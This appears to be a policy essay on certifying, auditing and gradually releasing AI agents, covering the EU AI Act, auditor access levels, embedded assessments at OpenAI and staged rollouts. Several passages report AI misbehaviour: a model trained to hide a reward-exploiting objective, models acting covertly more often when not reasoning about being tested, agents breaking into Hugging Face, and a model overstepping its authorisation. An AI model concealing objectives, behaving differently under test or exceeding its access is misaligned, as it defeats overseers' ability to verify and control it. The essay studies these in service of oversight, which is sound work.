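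This update is unlikely to count as a substantial modification of A. But a high-risk score now describes a different group of patients, so B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range their vendors validated. C could start missing patients who are getting worse even though nobody has changed it. Each of the four systems would still have a valid assessment, and it's unclear who would be responsible for assessing them together.

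White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (May 2025) said it was unclear how much fine-tuning turns a general-purpose model into a new one. Guidelines the Commission issued that July partly answer this. As CERRE summarises them, a company that modifies a model may become its provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning that only made the retailer's agent more generous with refunds would probably not have such an effect, but it could easily invalidate the auditor's result.

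### Deciding when to renew

The AI Act requires a new assessment when a change is important enough, so much depends on who decides that. In most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system, so it will usually be the first to judge whether an update requires another assessment. An authority may disagree later if it finds out about the change.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moves part of the decision to the beginning. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it recommends that a manufacturer who expects to update an AI-enabled medical device describe three things in its application:

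1. the specific changes it plans to make;
2. how it will develop, test and introduce them;
3. the benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will reduce the risks.

The FDA reviews this plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance divides the second part into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker of the skin-cancer program could plan to retrain it on photographs from newer phones and commit to releasing a new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one on a separate set of images. The guidance is not binding. It also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

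European providers can do something similar by including planned changes in the first assessment. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, whereas a provider that assesses its own system also approves its own plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan to "improve the model" could cover almost anything, so a plan is useful only if it is specific enough to exclude some updates.

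A certificate with a fixed expiry date expires even if nobody reports a change. Under the AI Act, a notified body can extend a certificate only after a re-assessment. Before the certificate expires, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict it if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct this in time, according to the European Commission's text of Article 44. These rules do not cover providers that assess their own systems, because they have no certificate from a notified body.

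The Act's maximum terms of four and five years are also long for an AI agent. The retailer's agent went from two tools to ten in one year, and a four-year expiry date would not have triggered a new assessment in that time. With a shorter term, changes would be assessed sooner, but the owner of an unchanged system would also pay for more assessments. Even an unchanged system may need reassessment, because its users and the people trying to defraud them change.

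Monitoring data could trigger renewal when an agent's behaviour gets worse. Suppose the certificate allows the agent to fail in 1 per cent of conversations, and staff review a random 1,000 each week. They would expect about ten failures, so the threshold for a new assessment could be set at 20 in a week. An agent that stays at 1 per cent would reach that threshold by chance about once in 300 weeks. If its failure rate doubles, it has roughly an even chance of triggering a reassessment in any given week, and a better than 90 per cent chance within four weeks.

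This works for common failures, but reviewers will see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations only about once every two years. Incident reports are more likely to reveal it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and take corrective action when needed, but it does not set a failure rate that triggers re-assessment. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

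None of these triggers works well for slow drift. If twelve monthly updates each reduced accuracy by half a percentage point, the total loss over a year would be six points, yet each update might pass as routine. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. This would be cheaper than a full re-assessment, provided someone keeps the original results for comparison. Levy and Perl's proposal has an advantage here, because a new test with the same failure limit and range of inputs either confirms the old certificate or invalidates it.

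### Costs, delays and ignored limits

Renewal can be expensive for companies that update their systems every few weeks. EU product guidance reduces the cost by allowing a manufacturer to reuse tests and documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. If the retailer adds a tool for changing addresses, the auditor could concentrate on conversations in which that tool is available. Reusing earlier work helps much less when the vendor replaces the model, since new weights can affect any behaviour. The auditor can rerun the scripted conversations cheaply, but people may have to check many of the results again.

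Waiting for approval can also delay a fix. If a flaw causes ten wrong refunds a day and an independent evaluation takes 20 business days, about 280 wrong refunds will be made during the wait. Delaying a fix to a medical device or a security flaw could be far more serious. CERRE argues for keeping routine updates outside the substantial modification rules, so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's series had support or input from members that would benefit from this, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the argument is sound, if incomplete. CDEI's interviews in other industries found the same tension between making certification robust to change and making it flexible enough to allow change.

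One compromise would be to treat changes that restrict a system differently from changes that extend it. The retailer could immediately switch off a faulty tool or send all refunds to staff, and have the auditor check afterwards. Restoring the tool or adding another would have to wait for tests. Removing a tool can have side effects, such as the agent looking for another way to complete the task, but it will usually leave the agent fewer ways to cause harm.

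Users can ignore the limits. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs anyway. The employer might then have unknowingly become the provider of a high-risk system, which one lawyer in the article calls a "massive time bomb". The threat of liability gives employers a reason to train staff and restrict what the assistant can do, but it works less well if the employer never learns of the misuse.

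The original provider may not learn of the change either. CERRE finds no direct duty in the Act for a company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and a provider with many customers may be unable to monitor how they all use its system. The Omnibus now specifies some of the help that an original provider owes a company that becomes the new provider. The original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant.

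The provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is understandable, since a provider should not have to support a use it has forbidden. But a customer who violates the prohibition, knowingly or not, has no right under this rule to learn how the system is likely to fail.

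## Giving auditors wider access

The retailer's auditor could only send the agent messages and read its replies. The auditor could count bad answers this way, but could not learn that the retailer planned to add eight tools. The auditor also could not tell whether the model itself had refused a thief's message or a separate filter had blocked it.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and studies the outputs. The auditor can run a fixed set of questions, try to trick the agent by hand, or have software vary a prompt and keep the versions that come closer to causing a failure. These methods can cover any untested condition that someone can think of and simulate, such as complaints in Polish. But black-box access does not let the auditor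 test the system's components separately. If a filter blocked every fraudulent request in the test, the model behind it might have complied with all of them had they got through, and the result would be weak evidence of the system's safety once the retailer changed the filter.

Grey-box access also gives auditors a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability of each possible next word. Suppose the agent refuses a suspicious refund request, but the probabilities show that it would pay one time in a thousand. An auditor who sees only replies would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no payment in 500 repeats of the request. Grey-box access mainly reveals rare outcomes in conditions the auditor has already chosen, though the auditor can also use the probabilities to search for more dangerous prompts.

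White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. It also gives them gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. An attack program can use gradients to calculate which change makes a failure more likely, and so find strange prompts that no tester would write. Fine-tuning shows what the model could do if someone modified it, including things that safety training had suppressed but not removed. Auditors can also alter the internal activity directly, but this may cause a failure that no real prompt could, so such findings need a second check.

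Outside-the-box access gives auditors information about the system, such as its training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. The retailer's logs would show how many customers write in Polish, and its plans would show the eight new tools. An auditor might also find the test conversations in the agent's training data. An auditor who wants to know q, the share of use outside the tested region, will learn more from the logs than from the model's weights.

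One kind of access can't replace another. An auditor with a complete copy of the weights still can't inspect the training data, and reading every document doesn't show how the agent handles a refund. Casper and colleagues found that the voluntary outside audits of leading models publicly known as of January 2024 had involved black-box access and limited documentation. They want auditors to disclose what access they had, which matters most when an audit finds no problems.

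*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this claim is too strong for models that can recognise tests.

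### O'Neil's defence of black-box audits

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, goes through Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits one by one in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. They had argued that black-box auditors must guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people.

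She agrees that a black-box auditor can't study the components separately, but she thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and engineers should find the cause. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She thinks most explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and she doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests.

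Much of this is persuasive for the systems O'Neil has in mind, which make large numbers of similar decisions about people. If a health-care algorithm disadvantages black patients, its past decisions can show this without anyone inspecting the model's internals. But under Casper and colleagues' definitions, records of those decisions are a form of outside-the-box access, and an auditor who could only query the algorithm would not have them. The two sides therefore disagree less about what an auditor needs than their titles suggest.

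There is also no historical data for an unreleased system or for a tool the retailer added yesterday. Knowing why a failure happened can help an auditor as well as an engineer. If the agent paid a thief because it trusts any message that looks like an order confirmation, the auditor can predict that it will make the same mistake when the message is in Polish.

### Do auditors with more access find more?

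Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model an objective that it would not admit to:

1. They trained it on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents described quirks that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate.
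2. They trained it to exploit these quirks, and to conceal that it was doing so.
3. They asked four teams, who did not know how the model had been trained, to find out what was wrong with it.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it.

The result fits the case for wider access, but only four teams took part. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the chance of it being the team with the least access would be one in four. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as a success for interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal activity. But the successful teams could also search training data that described the quirks in plain words, so comparing the teams can't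 show how much the tools contributed. A developer who accidentally gave a model a hidden objective would be unlikely to leave documents describing it.

Seth and Sankarapu also cite results for linear probes. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal signals, using weights learned from examples that people have labelled honest or deceptive. The probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of honest answers, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive ones.

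These scores are very good, but most alarms would still be false if deception were rare, as with the retailer's runtime detector. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. Researchers must also train the probe on deception they can recognise, often because they asked for it. They can't easily check whether it would catch a model that deceives for reasons of its own. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could also train a model to produce signals that pass the probe without making the model more honest.

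Some kinds of access matter because they let testers change what a model believes about the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that, in its experiment with OpenAI's o3, removing the model's reasoning about evaluation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A black-box auditor can't edit a model's reasoning, so it would have reported a rate close to 13.2 per cent in the first experiment.

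Anthropic found something similar when it probed the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model. The model's written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8 per cent of the time, but the probes indicated awareness of being tested 6.5 per cent of the time. Apollo earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from a rule that gave evaluators more access, but this doesn't explain Anthropic's figures.

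### Claims that behaviour can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu of Lexsi Labs argue that governments now ask for evidence that auditors have no means of producing. They think behavioural tests are enough to support claims about bias, robustness within stated limits, and the presence of an ability. For example, a model that writes a working exploit once can write exploits. But they think such tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

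This can be put as a calculation. Let π be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and let h be the chance that such a model passes anyway. If models without one always pass, the probability after a pass is

πh / (πh + 1 − π).

If π is 10 per cent and the model conceals its objective perfectly (h = 1), the probability stays at 10 per cent however many tests it passes. If h is 0.5, it falls to about 5 per cent, and if h is 0.01, to about 0.1 per cent. Behavioural tests are therefore useless for this purpose only if concealment is perfect, so Seth and Sankarapu's claim that such tests "cannot" support these conclusions is too strong. Seth and Sankarapu are right that an auditor can't work out h from the passes. The same formula applies to a probe, and its h is just as hard to establish for objectives that nobody planted.

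The audit gap is the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence requires, A, and the access independent auditors can get, V. The estimate of this gap covers 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, 17 adopted in 13 jurisdictions after 2019 and four included for comparison. V was the highest level of access that organisations such as METR, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. An instrument was rated green if V was at least as high as A, amber if controlled access could close the gap, and red if auditors would need access that no one provides at scale.

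Of the seven main cases, California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, was rated red. The EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models were rated amber, as were instruments from South Korea, India, the Council of Europe and the OECD. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, was rated part green and part amber, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test.

The coding is rough at best. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also rank outside-the-box access between black-box and grey-box access, although it is a different kind of access, not a different amount. In their table, California and the EU accept evidence at the same level of access but get different colours, so the colour must also depend on a judgement about the claims each law makes. The distinction between the two kinds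 of claim is still useful to anyone writing a certificate. Behavioural evidence is enough to support "the agent refunded the wrong person in none of 500 tests", but not "the agent has no tendency to deceive customers".

### Rights to access

Regulators can get more access than private auditors. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks (those large enough to affect the EU as a whole), or to judge compliance if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is broad enough to include most white-box methods, but it is for investigating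 particular models and does not produce a routine audit of each one.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to that. Providers of the riskiest models who sign it agree to have independent outside evaluators test those models as well, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. Apollo notes that, under the code, adequate access for in-house evaluators can include a model's written reasoning, internal activity and gradients. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the provider can show that they don't need it. This seems a sensible default, since the provider has already judged the access useful enough to give its own staff.

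California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, relies on disclosure and incident reports instead. An audit mandate such as Illinois's requires developers to be audited, but how much an auditor can find out still depends on the access the mandate guarantees. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and O'Neil's methods are well suited to those audits.

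The White House Accord, a pledge that six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, so it gives evaluators no enforceable right to access. NPR reports that evaluators may also have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer can test its public model as customers do, but they risk losing their accounts or being sued if the developer's terms forbid the attacks they want to try. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence called for legal and technical protections, or safe harbours, for such work. One of them, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, described attacks that extracted personal information from a model's training data and stole parts of a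 commercial model. Developers need to know about such flaws, but their lawyers could easily mistake the research for theft.

Safe harbours let more people use the access that already exists, though they don't make that access deeper. A hundred independent testers with different languages and interests will try conditions that the retailer's auditor would never have listed.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

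In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". The promises followed the discovery that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

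OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, code and flagged behaviour | OpenAI chooses the employees they can talk to and may withhold some information |
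| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model from during training, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run only |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
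| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

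If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Employees might still hesitate to report something awkward. The newsletter thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration, and suggests this could have a chilling effect. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an overpromise that the company wants to walk back quietly.

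Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR also got a narrower scope than it had asked for, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run, but thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

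Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because those models can do harm without ever being released. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

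Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. The paper treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential.

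That right improves on OpenAI's earlier contracts. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to submit publications for written approval and made the contract's terms confidential. METR had already seen unreleased models and their raw reasoning at several companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose. Readers of the new reports should at least be able to tell what the assessors could not examine.

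### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states one worry about these arrangements. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates it. Three outside researchers first got two days at OpenAI, then were invited back twice, for a total of six days. They had access to far more material than they could check themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

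Starting with a specific claim helps an assessor. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive for subversion and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An observation can count against either of these, whereas an assessor invited only to look around may come away with just impressions.

Seth and Sankarapu propose a stricter procedure. A developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

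1. a probe that detects when a prompt calls for refusal;
2. an experiment showing that the model refuses less often when someone disables particular components;
3. a comparison showing that the relevant structure appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would set minimum scores in advance, repeat the analysis with a fixed computing budget and publish the result even if the analysis could not be reproduced. Requiring publication is especially valuable because a developer could otherwise keep disappointing audits quiet. But an auditor can directly test the behaviour in the example, refusing to help with weapons. The example does not show how the procedure would establish that a model has no hidden objective, which is the sort of claim that led Seth and Sankarapu to propose the procedure.

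An assessor can also produce useful evidence by reviewing a developer's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check the developer's own methods and conclusions from those that apply independent methods. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, outside experts reviewed how it had estimated what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning them. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected others. Few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the experiments. But reviewers who only read a company's tests can miss risks that the company didn't think to test.

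### Security and trade secrets

If an auditor's copy of the weights leaks, the developer can't get it back. Whoever has it can remove the safety training and run the model without monitoring. Attackers can also misuse probes, because a method that locates the part of a model responsible for refusals can help them disable it.

Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks enough to allow deep access. One option, which they call de facto white-box access, is to let auditors run any analysis through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Another is to have auditors work in a secure room on site, under legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. OpenAI's assessors will work on site, as in the second option.

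Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the auditor can run agreed analyses without seeing the weights. Seth and Sankarapu consider this practical for some analyses of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the full procedure on models with more than about 400 billion. Auditors of the largest models will therefore probably have to work on the developer's machines, which makes it harder to prove that they examined the same model that customers use.

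According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a document it has never seen, and even a justified refusal could be convenient for OpenAI. Transluce will partly address this problem by publishing which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its own conclusions. Readers could also learn something from the number of refusals if the list is long.

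*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. Software researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers don't learn about a flaw before it is repaired. The delay should have a maximum length, since a company could otherwise postpone publication by never completing the repair.

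### Who pays the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result, but some decline the money. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing a fee removes one conflict of interest, but an unpaid assessor still needs the company's permission to come back. Transluce could lose the broader assessment planned for early 2027 by writing a harsh report, even if nobody at OpenAI mentions a connection.

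Goodfire's role is different, because it will help OpenAI debug its models as well as publish findings. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire may do valuable safety work, but it fits O'Neil's description of an engineer better than O'Neil's description of an auditor.

Some reformers want independent verification organisations to take over auditing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the basic design. A government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a limit on a certain kind of harm, and licenses private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. Companies must hire one of these organisations, which compete to develop better and cheaper methods. Some versions also give verified companies some legal protection. The government would not need enough specialists to examine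 every model itself, and licensed verifiers could have access rights that no company could negotiate away.

The usual objection is that credit-rating agencies worked in a similar way. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and they could take their business to a more generous agency. The agencies gave top grades to many securities that later failed. AI developers could likewise look for the verifier most likely to approve their models.

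Supporters reply that the government would supervise the verifiers and withdraw the licence of any that was too lenient. This answers the objection only if the government also checks the quality of the verdicts. American regulators officially recognised the big credit rating agencies and built their ratings into financial rules, but a 2006 law barred the regulators from regulating the substance of the ratings. The reply would be stronger if the government assigned verifiers to companies and paid them from a levy on the industry, so that a developer could neither choose its verifier nor take away its income.

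Supervision would also be harder for AI than for mortgages. Mortgage defaults exposed the bad ratings within a few years, but a verifier that overlooks a one-in-10-million catastrophic failure may keep a clean record for a long time. The supervisor would have to repeat a sample of the verifier's assessments rather than wait for an accident, and would need the same access as the verifier.

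## Testing and releasing in stages

Customers will use the retailer's agent in ways nobody has thought of yet, however much access an auditor gets. The retailer could discover some of these uses by releasing the agent gradually. It might start with 1 per cent of its English-speaking customers and refunds of up to £20, then add more customers, allow larger refunds and finally offer Polish. This is a staged release, in which a company widens a system's use step by step and bases each decision on evidence from the previous step. Each stage brings conditions that the auditor didn't test, but the small number of customers and the £20 limit reduce how much money the retailer could lose if the agent does something unexpected.

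Each stage ends with a gate, where someone decides whether to widen the release, hold it at its current size or withdraw it.

### What a gate needs

Before a stage begins, the retailer should settle:

1. a measure, such as the number of wrong refunds in a random sample of conversations that staff check;
2. a threshold, such as no more than three wrong refunds in 10,000 conversations;
3. a person who can stop the release without asking the sales team;
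4. a way back, such as staff who can take over refunds and a procedure for recovering payments.

If nobody sets the threshold beforehand, people who have worked on the agent for months will decide what is acceptable after seeing the results. Suppose the sample contains six wrong refunds. A manager may point out that two were borderline, that human staff make mistakes too and that customers like the agent. All of this may be true, but the manager could have said the same about ten wrong refunds.

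OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds in advance. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. Someone still has to judge what "sufficiently" means, and the people who can stop a release work for the company that would profit from it.

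OpenAI nevertheless applied its own release gate in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, on which the model did better than its predecessors. A gate that measured only one of these could therefore reward a developer for making the other worse.

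Some proposed gates give no one the power to stop a release. In May 2026 the White House was considering a government review of new models that would not necessarily block their release. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

Rolling back a release also has to be fast enough to limit harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI designed its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions in 30 minutes, but only three or four in 35 seconds. Speeding up the alert would therefore prevent much more harm than speeding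 up the shutdown, but neither would reverse what the agent has already done.

### How large the next stage can be

The zero-failure bound can help the retailer choose the size of each stage. If the agent completes n tasks without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than about 3/n. Suppose the next stage has k times as many tasks. The expected number of failures in that stage is then at most

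(3/n) × kn = 3k,

or three times the expansion factor. It doesn't depend on how many tasks the agent completed in the earlier stage, only on how much larger the next stage is.

| Stage | Tasks | Expansion | Highest likely failure rate beforehand | Expected failures, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 10,000 | – | – | – |
| Limited release | 200,000 | 20-fold | 0.03% | 60 |
| General release | 20 million | 100-fold | 0.0015% | 300 |

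The last row assumes that the limited release also has no failures. If the retailer skipped the limited release, the number of tasks would grow 2,000-fold in one step, and the upper limit on expected failures would be 6,000. If it instead doubled the number of tasks at each stage, it would need eleven stages to reach 20 million, with at most six expected failures in each. At one month per stage, that would take almost a year.

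These limits apply if the retailer lets each stage run to the end. If it stops the release at the first wrong refund, the number of failures depends mostly on how quickly it notices the mistake. If the true failure rate is 0.03 per cent and the limited release handles 10,000 tasks a day, the agent will make about three mistakes a day. A retailer that reads complaints daily might stop after three or four mistakes, whereas one that reads them weekly could have more than 20.

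A stage with a few failures can still be informative. If the agent fails twice in the 200,000 tasks, the 95 per cent limit on its failure rate is about 0.003 per cent, and the general release could bring up to 630 expected failures instead of 300. At £20 each, they would cost at most £12,600, which the retailer may accept. The same number of failures would be harder to accept if each one exposed a customer's medical records.

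Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a more sophisticated version of this approach for driverless cars, in which developers keep the risk of accidents acceptable during the roll-out and use the cars' safe operation to date as evidence for extending it. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, the method calculates a conservative lower bound on the chance that the cars will operate without failure for a limited future period. An earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), aims only for moderate confidence about the early phases of operation.

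The period ahead has to be limited because, as Strigini (2021) notes, a clean record alone can't give confidence in a much longer future.

### When the next stage brings new kinds of use

The rule of multiplying the expansion factor by three is valid only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Suppose 1 per cent of the 20 million tasks in the general release are refunds in Polish, which didn't occur in the limited release. The agent's clean record puts no limit on failures in those 200,000 tasks. If it fails in 5 per cent of them, there will be 10,000 failures, compared with the maximum of 300 calculated using the rule.

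Some of the earlier evidence may still be relevant. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows how an assessor can use it when a driverless car moves to a new environment or gets new software, if the assessor partly knows how the old and new failure rates are related.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) includes a worked example that suggests how much evidence from an old domain can add when a vehicle moves to a new one. The assessor starts 80 per cent confident in the vehicle and 90 per cent confident that it is no worse in the new domain than in the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new domain, and none in the old one, confidence in the vehicle is 84.4 per cent. If the vehicle has also completed 1,000 clean scenarios in the old domain, confidence is about 89.9 per cent, and more driving there would add very little.

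This example is also favourable because adverse scenarios are rarer in the new domain (9 per cent) than in the old one (14 per cent). For AI agents, they often become more common, as agents move from cooperative early users to a public that includes thieves.

A safer approach is to start a separate count for each new kind of use. The retailer could run 300 tests in Polish, then offer Polish refunds in 3,000 conversations, while the English service continues at full size. Making one change at a time would also help. If the retailer adds Polish and the address tool in the same week and wrong refunds double, it won't know which to withdraw. But eight new tools and eight new languages would need 16 separate starts, even before considering how the tools and languages combine.

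### Dynamic certification

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, build a certification scheme on this idea. Instead of giving a system a certificate for passing a fixed set of tests, a regulator would keep a list of permitted pairs of uses and contexts, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and revise it as evidence came in. They propose these stages:

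1. **Early-phase testing.** In a laboratory or simulation, designers check that the parts of the system work together and model the environments it may meet.
2. **Transitional testing.** Testers use the system in the real world under tight control and deliberately put it in difficult situations to find out where it fails.
3. **Confirmatory testing.** People use the system for the permitted pairs while others monitor it closely.

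In one example, a delivery drone has to land wherever it is if it loses its wireless connection, and it might land on a delivery robot. It rarely loses the connection in a suburb, but concrete buildings in a city weaken the signal. A regulator could therefore permit suburban deliveries and forbid urban ones. The designers could then have the drone land only on roofs, which would remove this hazard and might justify permitting urban deliveries too.

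*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that a regulator first certifies for rural areas in daylight, then for busier areas or for flying at night. If the drone's performance gets worse or a new risk emerges, the regulator can restrict or revoke these permissions.

Confirmatory testing can reveal that designers and users disagree about what counts as success. The retailer's agent might close complaints quickly, as its designers intended, when customers would rather wait longer for a fix. The auditor's test would not show the disagreement if its scoring rule also rewarded speed.

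Bakirtzis and colleagues warn that simply deploying and monitoring systems leads to repeated failures. In their scheme, regulators would have to predict how a system will behave in a new context before permitting it, which requires better models and simulations than exist today. They also assume that regulators can recognise and enforce good behaviour.

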